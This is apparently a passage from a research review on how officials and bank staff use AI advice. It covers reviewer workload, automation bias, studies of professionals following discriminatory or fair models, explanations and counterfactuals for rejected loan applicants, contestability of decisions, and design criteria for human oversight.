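A second review of all 670 claims would double the work. The office could limit it to the 291 claimants that officials would otherwise penalise at the current threshold (144 fraudulent and 147 honest). At nine minutes each, this would take about 44 more hours. If the second official is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, the number of honest people penalised would fall from 147 to 44, and confirmed frauds would fall from 144 to 115.

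The real benefit would probably be smaller because the two officials' mistakes are not independent. Both see the same flag, and they may lack the same document and share their organisation's priorities. The Data Protection Supervisor cites a study of 1,400 professionals in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. The second reviewer should at least read the file before seeing the first reviewer's decision, and perhaps before seeing the system's advice.

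Some cases need a specialist rather than a second opinion. An official who finds two conflicting income records may need to call the employer, which she cannot do in nine minutes. She should be able to pass the claim to a colleague with more time without the transfer counting against her targets. The office also has to reserve hours for that colleague, or the difficult claims will wait in another queue, perhaps with payments suspended.

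If a wrong decision still gets through, the organisation should look for causes beyond the last person who handled the file. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. An official who missed a fraud or suspended an honest claimant may have made a mistake, but it was also a mistake to give her only nine minutes to review the file.

### Training and loss of skill

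The Data Protection Supervisor recommends training reviewers on real cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias. For loan officers, these cases could be closed files with an outdated debt figure, a payment recorded under the wrong customer, or a self-employed applicant whose income the model misread. The training should also include correct recommendations, or the officers may learn to distrust the model.

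People also become less alert when errors are rare. Airport security staff face this problem because they hardly ever see a real weapon. Some airports use Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. A benefits office could likewise tell an official the right answer to each of its test cases as soon as she has decided, which would give her some of the feedback her normal work lacks.

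Over the years, reviewers may also lose the skill to decide without the system. In 1983, the psychologist Bainbridge described a related problem in which organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check whether the machine is doing it well. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched off after ice interfered with the plane's speed sensors. The pilots did not recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots lacked adequate training to fly without automation in such a situation.

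A loan officer's loss of skill would be less dramatic and harder to notice. She might still decide most files correctly by following a model that is usually right, and her manager would discover the problem only when the model failed or the bank withdrew it. New employees may never acquire the skill. The bank can reduce this risk by giving each officer perhaps two of every forty files without advice, and by having new employees decide cases under supervision before they start to use the model.

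## What do officials and bank staff ask for, and how do they use AI advice?

People who work with AI advice mostly ask for explanations they can understand quickly and use to justify a decision to someone else. Many also want to know how often the advice has been right and when they should overrule it. But in an experiment with 1,411 bankers and recruiters, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only slightly more than half the time, and they followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

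### Explanations that staff can use and defend

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, about how they weigh explainability against accuracy, compliance, cost and speed. The interviews took place between April and November 2025. Interviewees put accuracy and compliance first, and saw an AI system without them as a liability, however easy it was to understand. Speed and cost determined whether a system was practical, and ease of understanding affected whether staff would trust it, use it and be able to defend its advice. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

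Evite and colleagues also cite research on how staff use explanations. Most staff are comfortable with numbers but are not AI specialists, and they need to write a note for the file or answer a regulator's question. A reason such as "Debt exceeds 45% of income" serves that purpose even if the debt figure is out of date.

For *A Conceptual Model for Implementing Explainable AI by Design*, van den Berg, Kuiper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 employees at two organisations in the Netherlands, a company that lends to small businesses and a bank with over 3 million customers. The interviews covered four uses of AI, including accepting new business customers and managing arrears. From them, the researchers identified 46 kinds of decision that someone has to make before a system can provide proper explanations, such as who needs an explanation, what it should contain and how to test it. They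 grouped these into 17 categories, and two focus groups added another.

The employees disagreed about how much accuracy they would give up for a model they could understand. A data engineer at the bank would accept an opaque model only if it was substantially better, and even then he would first try to use what it had learned to build a simpler one. A risk manager at the lender preferred the more accurate model, as long as he could understand which inputs it used and the results made sense. One of the bank's senior risk managers wanted a record of who was responsible for giving the explanation and how, and wanted staff to be trained to give it.

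None of the 15 people had the job title of loan officer or customer adviser. The Dutch model therefore mostly reflects the views of people who build, manage or check AI systems. Employees with many files to process may well want different things.

### What unemployment consultants wanted

Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining It Your Way*, worked with five consultants at Estonia's unemployment insurance fund who use an AI tool called OTT every day. The fund has used OTT since 2020. It predicts whether an unemployed person will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors behind the prediction, such as education, language skills and whether the person has a driving licence. Some staff use it to decide how case managers should spend their time. Case managers use it to choose measures for a client, perhaps a language course.

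In a workshop, the consultants discussed problems with OTT and designed better versions of its screen on paper. They wanted detailed feedback and suggestions that would help them create success stories for their clients. Five people are too few to show how common these wishes are. Consultants need to know what to do next, so their request differs from that of finance professionals, who need to justify a decision.

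The second request is hard to meet because a factor that predicts employment may not cause it. Suppose OTT gives a client a low chance of finding work and lists the lack of a driving licence as a main factor. The case manager might reasonably suggest driving lessons, but they might do little for this client. The model has only learned that people with licences found jobs more often in the past, and those people may also have had more money or lived nearer to employers. Before putting a recommended measure on the screen, the agency should check whether similar clients who took it did better than those who did not.

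### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in Italy and Germany to find out how professionals use AI advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first needed real outcomes to predict, so they recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In one task, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and completed 61 sets on average. In the other, they decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. They could choose any amount, and repaid 108 points on average.

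The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The fair version used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

Finally, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters chose people for the adding task, and bankers chose people to lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the discriminatory one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a separate grade for each characteristic, so a man might get two pluses for being male. Participants were told that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate. All participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

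### How often they followed the advice

When one applicant had a much better grade than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Over 12 such pairs, this is 6.6 matches, compared with 6 from tossing a coin. Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, contrary to what Gaudeul and colleagues had expected. Still, a better grade raised an applicant's chances of being chosen, even after the researchers took the applicant's characteristics into account.

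The table compares the average results of participants' own choices with what they would have achieved by always following the AI.

| Participants | Their own choices | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Bankers, discriminatory AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Recruiters, no AI | 59.1 correct sums | – |
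| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 correct sums | 61.2 correct sums |
| Recruiters, discriminatory AI | 59.9 correct sums | 64.8 correct sums |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The advice did not improve their results, although they would have done better if they had followed it. The models' advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and did not test them on a separate group.

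Ignoring the advice also cost participants little. At the experiment's exchange rate, a banker with the discriminatory AI lost about 43 cents by not following it, and a recruiter about 84 cents. A real bank loses far more when a borrower defaults, and the loan officer may have to explain why she approved the loan.

Short accounts of the experiment can give opposite impressions of this result. According to EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), from the Joint Research Centre's own policy unit, participants "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were equally likely to follow advice from either AI. Both statements fit the 55% figure, but a reader of the second could easily conclude that the professionals did whatever the AI recommended.

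In a conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. They may be right, but no group received the same advice from a person, so the professionals might have ignored a human adviser just as often.

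### The effect on discrimination

Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. This was mainly due to the recruiters, as the bankers showed no significant preference for either group. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared.

The discriminatory AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the gender shift. They report in their summary that the AI introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed results that it reduced the existing bias against men. The effect on nationality is clearer: participants chose Italian applicants less often when they had this AI.

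Advice with this little influence can still change who gets chosen. If reviewers would otherwise have split evenly, a move from 50% to 55% changes 50 choices in every 1,000 pairs. No manager would notice this in one reviewer's files, and the reviewer probably wouldn't either.

The German professionals were biased against Italian applicants without AI, and the fair AI did not correct this bias. The AI was fair only in that it did not use gender or nationality as inputs. This does not guarantee equal treatment, because another input, such as income, may differ between men and women. The researchers removed the two inputs after first trying a method that reweights the training data, which could not protect both characteristics well enough at once.

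Gaudeul and colleagues also tested Khan's theory that even an unbiased AI can help a biased person discriminate. Suppose a man would produce work of quality 6 and a woman work of quality 7, and a manager prefers men unless the woman is better by at least 2 points. With accurate AI predictions, he sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without AI he has to guess, and if he overestimates the gap, for example by guessing 5 for the man and 8 for the woman, he hires the woman.

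The experiment did not support this theory. Before they saw any applicants, participants stated which types of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. These preferences affected their choices about as strongly with AI as without it, so the AI neither strengthened nor weakened participants' prejudices.

Participants' own accounts did not reliably reflect how fair the AI was or how often they followed it. They rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the fair one, although they had read which one they were using. People who reported relying on the AI more did not follow it significantly more often.

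### What participants said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each and asked them to think aloud while repeating part of the experiment. Seven of them also joined group workshops.

Most interviewees liked the idea of AI at work. They were happy to let it process data but were more cautious about its recommendations, and they doubted that it could judge how well someone had done in an interview. They were also more willing to accept its advice on minor decisions.

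When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they generally put the employer first. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI, although 71% of participants in the main experiment worked for companies with a diversity policy, and most of those thought it worked well. Evidently, loan officers need more than a general policy to know how to respond when a model marks an applicant down for being Italian.

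Interviewees repeatedly asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for more information about the applicant, such as a CV. In the workshops, people from finance also repeatedly asked to see how earlier recommendations had turned out.

The explanations also misled interviewees about how the AI worked. Interviewees believed that it judged age, income and education separately, and that only a person could consider how these factors affect each other. The models could combine factors, but LIME, the method behind the grades, adds up their separate effects, which Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge encouraged the mistake. Some participants may therefore have overruled the AI to add something it had already taken into account.

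### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that compared AI advice with human advice, a comparison the Joint Research Centre did not make. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the prediction conflicted with other evidence.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 ordinary citizens and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were not more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the expert in any of them, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

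This result suggests only that a label such as "AI recommendation" does not give advice special authority. People may still accept a lot of wrong advice. If they followed wrong advice 60% of the time whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, this test would find no automation bias.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. It varied the ethnic background of the person the advice was about. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction of high risk for someone from a minority that people already regard with suspicion.

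The effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had reason to expect a stronger effect with algorithms. A calculation looks neutral, so it may give people an excuse to act on a prejudice, and they may feel less responsible for the result.

Selective adherence can make a system's results more unequal even when reviewers correct many of its errors. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags ten claimants from a minority and ten from the majority. If an official clears three of the minority claimants and six of the majority claimants, the number of people wrongly accused falls from 20 to 11, but the minority's share of them rises from half to seven in 11.

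### Civil servants after a scandal

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. Shortly before the experiment, the Dutch public had learned that an algorithm the tax authorities used in childcare benefit decisions treated nationality as a sign of risk, and that the resulting decisions discriminated against minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms.

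Other research makes this explanation plausible. Gaudeul and colleagues cite an experiment by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a biased AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington in which people's hiring choices reflected the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

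But unlike the second Dutch experiment, the third took place after the scandal and used civil servants instead of citizens. Either difference could explain the result. Civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence, or they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered carefully. If the scandal was the reason, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal or as new staff arrive.

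There is some evidence that professionals follow advice selectively in other ways. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten and colleagues in which police officers were more likely to follow AI advice when it matched their own professional judgement. This is less troubling than following a stereotype, because an experienced officer's judgement may be good, but it means the advice has least effect when the officer is wrong and most needs it.

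### How several people share one credit decision

In most experiments, one person reads the case, sees the advice and decides, but in a bank different people may carry out these steps. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), uses interviews with people involved in lending to describe this division of work.

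A credit agency usually calculates a score from data such as income, existing debts and repayment history. The bank feeds the score into its own model, which marks the application green for approval, red for refusal or yellow for review. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who examines the applicant's finances and makes the final decision.

| Who | What they contribute | What they may not know or control |
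|---|---|---|
| Credit agency | The score | The applicant's current circumstances |
| Front-desk employee | Contact with the applicant, help with the form | The decision, if the light is green or red |
| Bank's model | Green, yellow or red | Facts that are not in its data |
| Risk analyst | The decision in yellow cases | Anything the front desk did not pass on |

One credit risk expert told HIIG that "it's humans who make the decision" in the end. This is true of the yellow cases, but in the others the model's output normally determines the outcome without an analyst looking at the file.

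Under this arrangement, the applicant who has just repaid his largest debt gives his letter to the front-desk employee, who can see that it is important but has no authority to change a red light. The risk analyst could act on the letter but may never receive it. A better explanation on the analyst's screen would not help if the case never reaches the analyst.

Exceptions are possible if someone asks for one. An adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He would not have thought it possible, but when he asked, a caseworker told him to process the application manually. Another adviser might have seen the result and sent the parents home, and the bank's records would show only a normal refusal.

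HIIG found that no person or institution had a full overview of the process. Some employees were unsure whether their bank's system used AI or fixed rules. According to HIIG, most banks still use fixed rules to assess creditworthiness. Staff who mistake one kind of system for the other may expect the wrong kinds of error. A fixed rule treats every parent on leave the same way until someone changes it, whereas a trained model may treat two similar parents differently. HIIG warns that staff who do not understand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

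The case study shows where information can get lost, but it does not measure how often analysts correct the model or how often they are right to do so. HIIG also goes beyond the evidence when it calls human expertise a guarantee of fair decisions, since it acknowledges that some employees are prejudiced against people in certain circumstances.

### Do results from online volunteers apply to professionals?

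Volunteers and professionals seem to share some weaknesses. Volunteers often accept wrong advice, as did the radiologists and trained tutors described earlier, and both groups give unreliable accounts of how much they rely on AI. A bank should therefore not assume that experienced staff will avoid a problem that researchers have found in volunteers.

The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Volunteers in Cau and Spano's loan experiment followed wrong recommendations 77% of the time on average, while the Joint Research Centre's professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time. The tasks were too different for this gap to show that professionals are more sceptical. The volunteers assessed one loan application at a time and had practised with feedback. The professionals chose between two strangers who might differ slightly in their ability to add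 numbers.

Recruiting professionals makes an experiment more realistic only if the task resembles their work, and that second task let them use little of what they know. They had no bank statements to check and no applicant to call, which may be why they did no better than chance. The researchers also excluded about a third of those who started the experiment for failing questions that tested whether they had understood it.

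A workplace also has conditions that almost all experiments lack. A loan officer has targets, a manager who may discourage overrides, and colleagues who can help with a difficult case. She also uses the same model for months and hears stories about its mistakes. Some of these conditions make over-reliance more likely and others less likely, so an online study can't show whether the bank's real rate will be higher or lower. Field data would settle this, but they are hard to get. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the University of Washington study, told HCAMag that real hiring data are almost impossible to access because of privacy concerns.

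Experiments with volunteers are still a cheap way to rule out poor designs. If people cannot understand a confidence display in a simple task, a bank has little reason to expect better from staff handling forty files. But a design that works for volunteers also needs testing with the bank's own employees.

The test should also cover everyone who shares the decision. A bank that tested only its risk analysts, using yellow cases, might find that they handle the advice very well. To learn what happens to the applicant with the letter, the bank would have to start a test case at the front desk, with a red light and a letter that proves the light wrong, and see whether anyone with the authority to change the result reads the letter.

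## What should the person affected by a decision be told?

People affected by a decision may want to understand it, correct wrong data, challenge it, or get a different result next time. Each purpose needs different information, so one explanation rarely serves all four. A good notice gives the main reasons for the decision, the data behind them, the roles of the AI system and the reviewer, and the way to appeal.

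Suppose the bank's model is a scorecard that recommends approval at 600 points, and the loan applicant who repaid his largest debt three weeks ago has 580. His score would rise by 4 points for each €1,000 less debt. The bank's records show that he owes €18,000, which still includes the €6,000 he has repaid.

| Purpose | What he needs to know | In his case |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the result | The main reasons, and who or what decided | High debts and a short credit history; a loan officer agreed with the model |
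| Correct wrong data | The figures used, with their source and date | Debts of €18,000, from an old credit report |
| Challenge the decision | The rule applied, the evidence considered and who can reconsider it | Another officer can review the file |
| Change a future result | A feasible change that would be enough | €5,000 less debt |

If the bank tells him only that €5,000 less debt would have been enough, he may assume that it knows about the repayment and that he has to pay off another €5,000. If it shows him the €18,000 figure and its date, he can see the mistake. The correction adds 24 points and brings his score to 604.

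### The smallest change that would be enough

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it and change a future one without describing how the model works inside. They propose counterfactuals, which describe how the facts would have to differ for the decision to change. Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible and leaves everything else the same.

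With a scorecard, this takes one line of arithmetic. The applicant is 20 points short and gains 4 points for each €1,000 less debt, so he needs to reduce his debt by 20 ÷ 4 × €1,000 = €5,000.

With a complex model, software has to search for the smallest change, which requires a way to compare a change in debt with a change in income. One measure that Wachter and colleagues tested is d = Σ |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k, where x_k is the person's value for an input, x′_k is the alternative value, and MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, which shows how much that input typically varies between people. Searching with this measure tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

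The mathematically smallest change may not be the easiest. Suppose each €1,000 of extra yearly income adds 2 points, so an extra €10,000 would also be enough. If the median absolute deviation is €5,000 for debt and €12,500 for income, the change in debt has a size of 1.0 and the change in income has a size of 0.8. The software would recommend the pay rise, although most applicants would find it easier to pay off some debt. Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest alternative is not always the most helpful, and suggest giving people several alternatives that take account of what they can change.

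### How the advice can fail

Some counterfactuals call for changes that a person cannot make. Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactuals for a model that scored law students from their grades, admission test results and race. For two of the five students in their example, getting an average score required a higher test result and being white. This is useless as advice, but it is strong evidence for a discrimination claim because it shows that the model depends on race. A bank that filters out unchangeable inputs to give better advice also removes this evidence, so it needs a separate test for discrimination. It should not treat a counterfactual that leaves out race as proof that the model ignores race.

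Changing one input may also change another. Suppose the scorecard adds 2 points for each €1,000 of savings, and an applicant with 580 points uses her savings to pay off €5,000 of debt. She gains 20 points for the lower debt but loses 10 for the lower savings, so she is still 10 short and would have to use €10,000 instead.

Wachter and colleagues' method treats inputs as independent. They defend this as a sensible assumption for finding errors in the data, since one wrong figure does not usually make another wrong, and note that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build. The assumption is much riskier when someone is about to spend their savings acting on the advice.

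Less debt, a higher income or a smaller loan might each be enough to get a rejected applicant approved. A bank that mentions only one of these makes the choice for the applicant, and could easily pick the one that earns it the most interest. Giving the applicant two or three realistic options would be fairer.

The model may also change before the person reapplies. If the applicant takes a year to pay off €5,000 and the bank raises the threshold to 610 in that time, he would have needed to pay off €7,500. The bank could honour its advice for a fixed period, perhaps six months, if the applicant's other circumstances stay the same. Otherwise it should say that the advice applies only to the current model. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the counterfactual applies only to the model's recommendation, so the bank should not present it as a promise of approval.

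### Help from a chatbot

A chatbot lets people turn down an impractical suggestion and ask for another. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) tested one with 34 people who played the role of patients at risk of heart disease. The chatbot used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and a separate model that predicted the risk. It suggested changes only to things that patients can influence, such as their weight. The paper also recommends fixed rules to block absurd advice, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less.

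Thirty-two participants used a chatbot to find ways to reduce a sample patient's risk, taking about three minutes on average. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so it is unclear how much the chatbot helped. It also used sample cases, so it does not show whether people would follow such advice in their own lives.

Participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on the tasks than novices and were more likely to check the suggestions against charts of the patient's data (65% compared with 29%). A bank should therefore not rely on applicants to notice when its chatbot gives bad financial advice.

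### Vague and specific notices

Many refusal notices are too general to serve any of the four purposes. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's second circular on AI, contrasts vague reasons with specific ones.

| Too vague | The actual reason |
|---|---|
| "Insufficient credit references" | Insufficient bank references, if the lender considers only references from banks and similar institutions |
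| "Insufficient projected income" | The applicant's profession |
| "Purchasing history" | Details such as the type of shop or the goods purchased |

An applicant who reads "insufficient projected income" may look for a better-paid job. If she learns that the lender counted her profession against her, she can ask whether that is reasonable or even legal.

The bureau has since withdrawn this circular, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but the example about bank references comes from Regulation B, which still applies.

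A vague notice to the loan applicant might read: "We cannot offer you a loan because you do not meet our lending criteria." A more useful one would be:

> We have refused your loan application, mainly because your debts are high compared with your income and your credit history is short. We used a debt figure of €18,000, from a credit report dated 2 March, and a monthly income of €2,600, from your February payslip. If either figure is wrong or out of date, you can send us a document with the correct one and we will reassess your application within five working days. A computer model recommended refusal, and a loan officer with the authority to approve the loan read your file and agreed. If you disagree with the decision for another reason, you can ask for a review within 30 days. A different officer, who can change the decision, will read your file and anything you add. Our current model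 would have recommended approval if your debts had been €13,000 or less and everything else had been the same, but an officer would still have made the final decision.

The bank can send this letter only if it is true. If the officer approved the recommendation in ten seconds without opening the file, the sentence about her role is false. If her reasons differ from the model's, the letter has to include hers too.

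The letter separates a correction from a review because an employee can often correct a debt figure in minutes. Someone who sends proof of a repayment should not have to wait behind people who dispute the bank's lending policy.

### What makes a decision contestable?

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about how contestability relates to explanations. The experts sorted 40 cards that described ways to explain or challenge AI decisions. They then advised a fictional benefit recipient flagged for possible fraud and the agency whose system had flagged them. The system is a real one that the French benefits agency CAF uses to estimate the risk of fraud in 13 million households. It flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation.

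The experts often thought that people need an explanation to challenge a decision, but they had two kinds in mind. A descriptive explanation covers how the system works and how it reached a result. A normative explanation covers the rules and reasons behind the decision and the use of the system, including who is responsible. Suppose the system flags a woman because her income varies from month to month. She learns from the descriptive explanation that this variation raised her score. To challenge the flag, she also needs a normative explanation of why the agency considers a varying income suspicious.

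She can challenge the decision alone or with others, in court or outside it, for instance through an ombudsman. A challenge to her own flag may fail if the data are correct and the agency followed its rules. One expert thought the woman in the example "doesn't stand a chance" because the choice of indicators was biased against people like her, and she could hardly change them. A group might do better by showing that the system flags poor households too often. An agency could make this possible by publishing how often it flags different groups, how many of those flags prove correct, and how many appeals succeed.

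Schmude and colleagues recommend creating more ways to challenge decisions outside court and involving citizens while a system is being designed. The experts in their study knew much less about these methods than about legal appeals. The study included no benefit recipients, who might care more about whether their payments continue during a review.

### Feeling a loss of control

Some people may object to AI in government even before it affects them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in the UK to read short descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some, officials did the work. In others, AI did it and brought benefits. The rest added a problem to those benefits: the AI's decisions were hard to challenge, the AI was hard to understand, or the government had come to depend on it.

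When the description mentioned only the benefits, average trust in government was higher with AI than with human officials (3.71 compared with 3.21). But people also felt a greater loss of control over government decisions, at about 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.14 for human officials. When they read that decisions were hard to challenge, their sense of lost control rose to 5.36 and trust fell below the level for human officials. The other two problems had similar effects. When the description included any of the three problems, at least about two thirds of people wanted the government to use less AI.

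This suggests that people care about being able to challenge decisions. But no description combined AI with an effective appeal, so the experiment can't show whether one would restore people's sense of control. An agency that looked only at trust might also conclude that it should advertise the benefits and keep quiet about the problems.

### Can an explanation make people accept an unjustified decision?

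Giving people reasons for a decision can probably make them feel fairly treated even if the reasons are poor, although none of these studies tested this directly. Schmude and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's view of how fairly they had been informed, but did not by themselves lead people to question the decision process. In another study they cite, counterfactuals led participants to challenge the system by revealing inconsistencies in it, so the content of the explanation seems to matter.

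"Even if" explanations need care. They describe a change that would have made no difference, such as "Even if you had asked for €10,000, we would still have refused." Such an explanation can save an applicant from a pointless second application. However, Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, cite psychological research in which such statements convinced people that the outcome would have happened anyway and reduced their regret. An applicant who feels this way may never check whether the bank used the right debt figure.

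Aryal and Keane developed a method that adds to an "even if" explanation the factor that keeps the result the same, for example "as you have a fair credit score". They showed 15 people 32 loan scenarios, each with a short and a longer version of the explanation, and asked which was more useful. People chose the longer one 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. These are preferences from a very small group, and nobody tested whether the longer version helped people understand the decision or find an error in it.

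A useful explanation can also serve the lender's interests. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who asked for $20,000 learns he could borrow $65,000. He may welcome the information, but it also encourages him to borrow more than three times what he asked for.

Organisations should therefore judge a notice by more than satisfaction or a low number of appeals. They could show volunteers sample notices, including some for decisions based on wrong data or an unlawful reason, and count how many people find the problem. A good notice leads more people to challenge wrong decisions without increasing challenges to correct ones.

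### Gaming, trade secrets and privacy

Organisations often object that people will use explanations to game the system. Wachter and colleagues list this among the main barriers to disclosure, along with trade secrets and other people's privacy. A counterfactual limits the risk because it reveals only what would change one result.

What the person does with the information also matters. An applicant who pays off €5,000 has reduced his debts, as the bank wanted. If he instead moves the debt into his brother's name for a month, his score improves even though he is no better able to repay. The bank can deal with this by checking how the debt was reduced. Secrecy would not stop people from trying. One expert in the study by Schmude and colleagues pointed out that people without any control adapt to whatever they believe the algorithm rewards.

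The objection is stronger in fraud detection, where people who know the precise threshold could stay just below it. An agency can withhold the threshold and still tell a claimant which facts it questions, such as an address she shares with another claimant. An honest claimant needs to know this to prove that the other person is only a flatmate.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an explanation, because a bank can state its main reasons and the applicant's own data without publishing its code or all its weights. If the letter also gave the applicant's score and the threshold, a competitor could work out that €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 4 points, and might reconstruct most of a simple scorecard from many such letters. The bank can leave out the points and still give the €5,000 figure. EU law, as described earlier, does not let a company refuse an explanation just by calling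 its method a trade secret.

The privacy objection is stronger for some types of explanation than for others. A list of similar past borrowers could identify one of them, especially in a small town, whereas a counterfactual can usually rely on the applicant's data alone. Fraud cases are harder because the evidence may include a neighbour's report or a partner's income. The agency can withhold the neighbour's name but should still tell the claimant what the allegation is.

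Agencies may also fear the extra work. One expert told Schmude and colleagues that if an agency explained its decisions properly, "they will be submerged by requests and contestation". That could happen, but clear notices may also prevent some appeals. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. With vague notices, 30 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do 90 of the others, who want to know why they were refused. With specific notices, 60 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do 70 of the others. The office then has 130 appeals instead of 120, but reviews twice as many wrong refusals. An office could find its own figures by sending each type of notice to a random half of the people it refuses, as long as both types meet the legal requirements.

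## How do explanation, confidence and process fit together in one design?

A reviewer needs evidence to check a recommendation, some sign of which recommendations most need checking, and enough time and authority to act on what she finds. If one of these is missing, the others may not help much. Most experiments have tested them separately, so an organisation that combines them should first try the whole design on its own staff and files.

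### What 330 design principles cover

Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, collected 330 principles from 35 papers and sorted them into 43 codes, or types. Their study is a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject.

The largest area, with 137 principles, is about the explanations themselves, such as what information they should contain. Only 8 principles are about the system's confidence, 8 are about encouraging users to question its results, and 7 are about testing the design. None of the 43 codes is specifically about staff numbers or managers' targets, although five principles are about considering the wider context in design.

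Hughes and colleagues label 15 of the papers as healthcare and none as banking or public administration. The closest are a few on insurance, including one on fraud detection. The search covered papers from before November 2023, so it did not include the experiments with language models described earlier.

The number of times a principle has been proposed also doesn't show whether it works. One paper contributed 42 of the principles, about one in eight, so a type of principle may be common partly because one team was very thorough. Seven principles recommend conversational explanations, but in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people with a language-model assistant seldom resisted wrong advice. Some principles are hard to combine, since ten recommend giving several explanations together and thirteen recommend simplicity.

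Hughes and colleagues conclude that human-centred explainable AI should mean a design process that accounts for where and how people will use the system, rather than a particular type of explanation. They accept that their analysis describes the field and cannot determine what good designs require.

### Ten criteria for a combined design

The table combines some of these principles with evidence from experiments and case studies. "Moderate" means experiments support the criterion, though mostly in tasks other than lending or benefits. "Weak" means support comes mainly from case studies or reasoning.

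| Criterion | Failure it prevents | Evidence | Main cost | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show dated evidence and its source beside each main reason | Reviewers accept advice based on wrong or old data | Moderate | Development; about a minute per file | Share of data errors in test files that reviewers catch |
| Resolve conflicting records before giving advice | The system gives confident advice from a wrong record | Weak | Staff time for each conflict | Share of decisions with a conflict still open |
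| Check that explanations match the model | A plausible reason hides the real one | Moderate | Technical tests after each update | How often a change to the stated reason changes the advice |
| Check confidence figures for each group | Reviewers trust an overstated figure | Moderate that figures are often too high; mixed that better ones improve decisions | Past cases with known answers | Gap between stated and actual accuracy in each group |
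| Ask for the reviewer's judgement first in selected files | The advice affects how she reads the file | Mixed: less over-reliance, little gain in accuracy | One or two minutes per file | Right judgements kept and right advice accepted |
| Match the number of files to the time they need | Reviewers ignore warnings | Weak | Staff hours | Errors in test files at different workloads |
| Make overriding as easy as agreeing | Busy or anxious reviewers follow the advice | Weak | New targets and sign-off rules | Time and approvals needed for each choice |
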